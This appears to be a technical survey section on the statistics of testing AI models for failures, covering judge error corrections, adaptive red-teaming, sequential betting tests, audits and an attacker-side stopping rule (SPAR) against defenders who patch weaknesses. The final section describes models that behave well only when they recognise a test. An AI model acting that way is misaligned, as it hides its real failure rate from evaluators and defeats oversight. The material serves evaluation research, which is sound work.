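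These corrected figures are probably too high. Multiplying 32% by the stated precision of 59% gives 19%, not 25%. The correction for 50 responses estimates the chance that at least one flagged response is a real failure, which depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. If they are, five flagged responses with a precision of 54% each would include a real failure 98% of the time. But if the judge is either right or wrong about all the flagged responses to a request, the chance stays at 54%, and the corrected success rate is only 35%. That is still almost twice 19%, so repeated sampling finds more failures even under the harsher correction.

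The two results are compatible because false positives matter most on prompts that rarely or never fail. Suppose the judge catches every failure and has an independent FPR of 1%, and the evaluator runs 100 trials on each of 100 prompts. If 90 of the prompts fail 5% of the time and the other ten never fail, the evaluator will count about 96 as broken, close to the true 90. If only 30 fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail, the count is about 74, more than twice the true number. A person could correct the count by reading each prompt's flagged responses until they find a real failure, which would take just over 100 readings out of 10,000 responses.

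## When inputs are chosen adversarially

Attackers look for prompts that make a model fail, so their prompts aren't a random sample. How much this weakens the guarantees depends on what the attacker controls. The bad prompts may be fixed before testing starts, an attacker may pick each prompt after seeing earlier results, or the failure rates may change in response to the test.

### One failing prompt among many

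If the prompts and their failure rates stay fixed throughout the test, the error guarantees of the SPRT and betting tests hold no matter who wrote the prompts. A prompt designed to break the model has a failure rate θ like any other. But the guarantees cover only the prompts that the evaluator tests, and no way of allocating trials can extend them to the rest.

To prove this, suppose there are M possible prompts and the evaluator can test at most m of them. Model A never fails, and model B always fails on one prompt and never on the others. When the evaluator tests model A, each prompt has some probability of being tested, and these M probabilities add up to at most m. At least one prompt therefore has a probability of m/M or less. Let that be the prompt on which model B fails. Both models give identical results until the evaluator tests that prompt, so the evaluator is equally likely to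 test it on either model, and misses it on model B with probability at least 1 − m/M.

If a model fails on only one of a million prompts, 10,000 tests miss that prompt at least 99% of the time. An evaluator who wants to clear a harmless model at least 95% of the time, and the model with one bad prompt at most 5% of the time, has to test at least 90% of the prompts. That is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Repeated trials don't help, because the bad prompt in this example causes a failure on the first trial.

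The proof assumes nothing about how prompts resemble each other, but real failures often occur across groups of similar prompts. If 1% of the prompts in a set always fail, 299 prompts drawn at random will include at least one of them 95% of the time. An evaluator who relies on such a sample is assuming that these groups are large enough for the sample to be likely to include a failing prompt.

A single hidden prompt also matters little to users who aren't looking for it, since it adds only 1/M to the overall failure rate when all prompts are equally likely. For such users, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed, such as a coding agent deleting an important database for the first time. Statisticians call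 this probability the missing mass and have long studied it for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a species they haven't seen before.

The method is a betting test that the developer can check after every session. The missing mass falls as testing reveals more kinds of failure, so the claim that it is above some limit usually starts out true and later becomes false. If all the money were bet from the first session, much of it would be lost by then, so the method spreads the money over bets that start at different times. On records of real coding-agent sessions, Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than a standard estimate corrected for repeated checks, and tighter even than an uncorrected estimate, which is valid for only one check.

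The guarantee requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a way the developer knows exactly. Neither condition holds when an attacker chooses the prompts. Even if the missing mass is below one in a thousand, some prompt may always fail, and an attacker who knows that prompt can send it every time.

### Prompts chosen after earlier results

Red teams, the people or programs that attack a model to find its failures, usually read each response and adjust the next prompt rather than work through a fixed list. A betting test remains valid when prompts are chosen this way if it tests a claim about every prompt the attacker might try.

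A bettor with starting wealth 1 can test the claim that every prompt tried fails at most 1% of the time by betting on a failure rate of 5%. Each failure multiplies the bettor's wealth by 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the claim is true, the next prompt fails at most 1% of the time even when the attacker uses earlier results to choose it, so the bet is fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then reaches 20 in at most 5% of tests. Two failures in the first seven trials are enough to reach 20, as are three in the first 47.

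If the wealth reaches 20, that is evidence that the model fails more than 1% of the time on at least one of the prompts tried, but it doesn't identify the prompt. The evaluator can find it by retesting the suspected prompts with new trials. The red team must also report every trial, because leaving out the attacks that didn't work would inflate the wealth.

Clearing prompts is harder. If the evaluator bets against the claim that every prompt tried fails at least 5% of the time, 73 passes on a single harmless prompt would be enough for the bet to succeed. To clear all the prompts tried, the evaluator has to run a separate bet on each one and wait until every bet reaches 20. As with a fixed set of prompts, this claim needs no correction for the number of prompts. It doesn't cover prompts the attacker never tried.

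#### An audit with two possible verdicts

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use bets of this kind to test two opposing claims. The first is that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use, and rejecting it means the audit has found a weakness. The second is that the auditor's search will have settled on a weak group by trial m, and rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

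The auditor can't declare a pass before trial m. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until then, any valid test rejects the second claim no more often than its permitted error rate, even when the claim is false. The results so far can't rule out finding a weakness in the remaining trials. Even after trial m, a pass shows that the system is robust in general only if the auditor's method is certain to find any weakness eventually, and then only in the limit as m grows.

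A long search also drains the bettor's wealth. After 1,000 passes, the bet on 5% against 1% would need 28 failures in a row to reach 20. If the bettor had set aside a thousandth of the starting money and used it for a new bet at that point, seven failures in a row would be enough. The most powerful test in the experiments divided the money among bets with different starting times and also learned which failure rate to bet on.

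Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could prove it in as few as 15 to 25 trials, but the system often passed audits that followed a plan made beforehand. In another experiment, the system extracted social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category, and an adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. These results support adaptive auditing for common weaknesses. The experiments looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs, which excludes weaknesses as rare as a single hidden prompt.

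### Attack success and real-world failure rates

The share of attacks that succeed differs from the failure rate ordinary users will see. Suppose one prompt in 100 fails half the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who draws prompts at random until one fails, then keeps sending that one, will succeed on about half of the repeat attempts.

| Trials in the test | Average share of trials that fail |
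|---|---|
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 49% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come only from how long the attacker continues. Weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the average in a planned adaptive test, but it doesn't work here. It requires a known, non-zero probability for every prompt at every step, and this attacker gives all the other prompts a probability of zero after the first failure. A human attacker usually can't state the probabilities.

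*CART* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that uses each test to help choose the next. For every model with a baseline for comparison, the system found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did. According to the paper, these results don't estimate failure rates in real deployment.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate that depends on a threat model. The threat model defines what counts as a success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often each occurs, and what resources attackers can use. Comparing two systems by rates based on different definitions is like comparing one treatment's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate. An evaluator ranking models by red-team results therefore has to give each model the same kind of attacker and the same number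 of attempts.

A failed attack campaign can still be strong evidence of safety if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These figures are illustrative, and measuring a campaign's actual success rates would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

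### Finding the worst prompt when rates change

If failure rates change during a test, an elimination rule can drop the worst prompt before most of its failures occur.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study an extreme version of this problem. Before the test starts, an adversary fills in a table with the result of every prompt in every round. The evaluator sees one entry per round and, after n rounds, has to name the prompt with the most failures in the whole table.

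In the worst case, choosing a prompt uniformly at random in each round is close to the best possible strategy. Under any rule, at least one of the K prompts gets at most about 1/K of the trials in the first half of the test. The adversary can put the decisive results on that prompt in that half and make the second half uninformative. This leaves at most about n/K useful trials, which is roughly how many uniform sampling gives every prompt.

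If the worst prompt's average failure rate is higher than the next one's by Δ, uniform sampling gives a wrong answer with probability at most

K exp(−3nΔ²/(28K)).

The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to K/Δ². For ten prompts and a difference of 4 percentage points, this bound falls to 5% at about 309,000 trials. With fixed rates of 5% for one prompt and 1% for nine, the better elimination rule needed about 10,000. The trial counts differ partly because the bound is loose at low rates.

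Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* that fewer trials can be enough when each prompt's failure rate is a linear function of known features, because trials on one prompt then also provide information about others. The evaluator needs accurate comparisons only between pairs of prompts that could be the two worst under some such function. Without this relationship between prompts, K/Δ² is still the right measure of how many trials are needed.

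#### A method for both fixed and changing rates

An evaluator who doesn't know whether the rates will change wants a method that is fast if they stay fixed and safe if they don't. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that no method can be best in both situations for every set of prompts.

Let Δ_k be the difference between the highest failure rate and the kth highest, and let Δ_1 equal Δ_2. For methods designed for fixed rates, the number of trials needed depends mainly on the largest value of k/Δ_k². For a method that must also withstand changing rates, it depends on the largest value of k/(Δ_1 Δ_k), which can be much bigger. For uniform sampling, it depends on K/Δ_1². The next table compares the three measures on examples from the paper.

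| Failure rates of the prompts | Fixed-rate methods | Methods that also withstand changes | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 50%, 19 at 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| One at 50%, one at 48%, 18 at 37% | 5,000 | 7,692 | 50,000 |
| 100 prompts, with Δ_k proportional to √k after the first | 3,200 | 22,627 | 160,000 |

These figures show relative difficulty, not exact numbers of trials. In the first row, robustness adds no difficulty because uniform sampling is already about as good as any other method. In the last row, it multiplies the difficulty by seven.

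The extra trials are needed because two situations are hard to tell apart. In one, a prompt has had the highest failure rate all along. In the other, its failure rate started low and later became the highest, but it still has fewer total failures than another prompt. The situations differ only in that prompt's early results, and a method that quickly concentrates on the leading prompts collects too few of these to distinguish them. If such a method almost always gives the right answer in the first situation, it will often give the wrong one in the second.

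The paper's algorithm, P1, never drops a prompt. It ranks the prompts by their estimated number of failures and tests the kth with a probability proportional to 1/k. With 100 prompts, the top-ranked prompt gets about 19% of the trials and the lowest-ranked about 0.2%, compared with 1% each under uniform sampling. P1's guarantee matches the best possible for a robust method, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 prompts, those factors multiply the complexity by more than 50, so the theory alone doesn't show that P1 beats uniform sampling in the last row of the table.

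The adversary in this theory fills in the whole table before the first trial, so it can't react to the test. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues only sketch an extension to adversaries that do react. They also point out that nobody can predict which prompt would fail in the round after the test, since the adversary can fill in that round arbitrarily.

### Opponents that repair their weaknesses

Lyu and Xu show that, under an extra assumption, one can predict the next round even against an opponent who watches the test and responds. In red teaming, the player is an attacker with several strategies, the opponent is a defender who may patch the model after each attack, and a model failure counts as a win for the attacker.

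The attacker plays practice games, decides when to stop, and then either selects one strategy for a final game or abstains. The strategy's value is its probability of winning the final game, after the defender has responded to the last practice game. The attacker wants this value to be at least a target q, such as 60%. For simplicity, the theory assumes q is above 50%, but similar results hold for lower targets.

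A method is valid if, against every defender whose repairs last, it has probability at most ε of selecting a strategy with a value below the target q. It is successful if it has probability at least 1 − ε of selecting, within N practice games, a strategy that meets the target. Success is required only when some strategy starts at least Δ above the target and no value falls by more than λ per game.

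#### Why the attacker must stop at a secret time

Suppose the attacker stops as soon as the wins and losses provide enough evidence, as in an SPRT. A defender who knows this rule and sees the same results knows when the attacker will stop, so the defender can leave the weakness open until then and repair it just before the final game.

The practice results are then the same as those against a defender who never repairs anything. A rule that selects the strategy 95% of the time against the passive defender also selects it 95% of the time against the watchful one, and is wrong every time it does. A valid rule can therefore select with probability at most ε even when the strategy would have kept working, so it can't be successful. Randomly choosing at the end whether to select or abstain doesn't help, because the defender has repaired the weakness either way. The stopping time itself has to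 depend on something the defender can't see.

Secrecy alone isn't enough, because the defender can also choose a repair time in advance, such as after game 500. The attacker must therefore keep the chance of stopping and selecting right after any particular game to at most ε. To select with a total probability of at least 1 − ε, the attacker needs at least (1 − ε)/ε possible stopping times, which is 19 when ε is 5% and 999 when ε is 0.1%.

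#### The private threshold

Lyu and Xu call their method SPAR, the Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule. Before the test, the attacker secretly draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1. The attacker then bets a small stake that the strategy's value is above the target. Whenever a win pushes the stake above a fixed cap, the surplus goes into savings, which later losses can't reduce. The attacker stops and selects the strategy once the savings reach the secret threshold.

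Suppose the target is 60% and the bet is on 65%. A win multiplies the stake by 0.65/0.60, or 1.083, and a loss multiplies it by 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. With ε at 5% and a long budget, the cap is about 0.046. Each win at the cap adds about 0.0038 to the savings, so after ten straight wins there is about a 4% chance that the attacker has already stopped. After a loss, the next win adds nothing because it still leaves the stake below the cap.

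Once a repair lowers the value below the target, the bets are unfavourable, so the attacker can expect to save at most the stake still in play, which the cap keeps small. Because the threshold is uniform, the probability of stopping during this period is at most the savings expected in that period. The cap is set so that these savings, including any from the game in which the repair happens, average at most ε. The defender learns nothing about the threshold from the attacker's choices, because the attacker plays the same strategy until the end. The theory also assumes that the defender isn't told when practice ends, so the final attack has to look like another practice game.

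#### The cost

An ordinary likelihood-ratio test with the same bet would select after 38 straight wins at an error limit of 5%, and after 87 at 0.1%. SPAR needs up to 260 and 13,000 straight wins to make selection certain. This reflects a general difference. For a fixed rate, the number of games grows in proportion to

q(1 − q) ln(1/ε)/Δ²,

while against an opponent who may respond it grows in proportion to

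q(1 − q)/(εΔ²).

At ε = 0.001, the factor ln(1/ε) is 6.9 and 1/ε is 1,000. At ε = 0.05, they are 3.0 and 20. The larger factor applies even if the defender does nothing, because the attacker has to guard against a possible repair.

Lyu and Xu prove that no valid method can avoid the 1/ε growth, but their lower and upper bounds are far apart. With a target of 60%, a strategy that starts at 65%, and ε = 0.001, they prove that at least 6,000 games are necessary, while the guarantee for SPAR requires up to 6.2 million. The strategy's advantage must also last long enough. In the same example, if the strategy's value can fall by more than about 0.0008 percentage points per game, no method can be both valid and successful, whatever its budget. A developer who patches a weakness within a few days of the first report could easily lower the value faster than that.

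When there are several strategies, or the attacker doesn't know Δ, the method first screens the strategies by playing each for two games, then four, then eight and so on. It runs SPAR only on the first one that passes a screen, so only that strategy needs the number of games that scales with 1/ε.

#### Simulation results

The simulations used a target of 60% and ε = 5%, with 20,000 runs of each setting. One strategy started above the target, and the others had a constant win rate of 55%. In two settings, the first strategy's win rate fell from 80% to 62% over 200 or 100 games, then much later to 59%. In the third, it started at 65% and fell to 62% after the strategy's 100th win and to 50% after its 100,000th win.

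Lyu and Xu compared SPAR with three other methods, all applied after the same screening. The likelihood-ratio test stops when its evidence reaches 20, the private block test evaluates the strategy on one randomly chosen block of games, and the fixed test uses all the games in the budget.

| | Fall over 200 games | Fall over 100 games | Falls after wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct selections, SPAR | 94.5% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
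| Correct selections, likelihood-ratio test | 79.6% | 78.6% | 53.3% |
| Correct selections, private block test | 29.1% | 30.1% | 49.9% |
| Correct selections, fixed test | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Average games, SPAR | 15,041 | 13,381 | 143,345 |
| Average games, likelihood-ratio test | 20,522 | 21,861 | 168,274 |

In each of these runs, SPAR either selected correctly or abstained. In about 95% of runs in the first two settings, the fixed test selected a strategy that no longer met the target, because it counted tens of thousands of wins from before the final decline.

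The likelihood-ratio test made no wrong selections either, so the simulations don't demonstrate the danger of a public stopping time. None of the simulated opponents timed its repairs to when the attacker stopped. Part of SPAR's advantage also comes from the choice of bet. The likelihood-ratio test always bet on 65%, which loses in the long run when the true rate is 62%, whereas SPAR's alternative came from the screening stage. A likelihood-ratio test with a better alternative would probably have come closer to SPAR.

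Lyu and Xu also replayed recorded attacks by coding agents against a simulated defender that tightened its monitoring. Their method kept the rate of wrong recommendations within the permitted limit.

#### What SPAR certifies

When SPAR selects an attack strategy, it certifies that the strategy still wins often enough in the next game. An abstention isn't evidence that the model is safe, because SPAR also abstains when the budget is too small, and another strategy may work. SPAR is therefore useful to a red team that has to show a weakness still exists, but not to a developer who wants to show that a model is safe to release.

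The guarantee depends on the assumption that repairs last. Once a strategy's value has fallen below the target, it must stay at or below the target while the attacker keeps using that strategy. The value may vary freely before then, and it may recover after the attacker switches strategies. A model update that accidentally reopens an old weakness while the attacker is still using the same strategy would break the assumption. Lyu and Xu leave open how much such recoveries would raise the error rate. They also note that an attacker who plans several attacks may prefer a smaller advantage that lasts, whereas SPAR accounts for only the next game.

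### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that fails 10% of the time in real use but never in a test it recognises will pass any number of such tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that when a model adopts a single policy for all the tests it recognises, more trials or other kinds of test can reveal little beyond that policy. To learn how the model behaves in real use, the evaluator needs trials that the model can't distinguish from real use.
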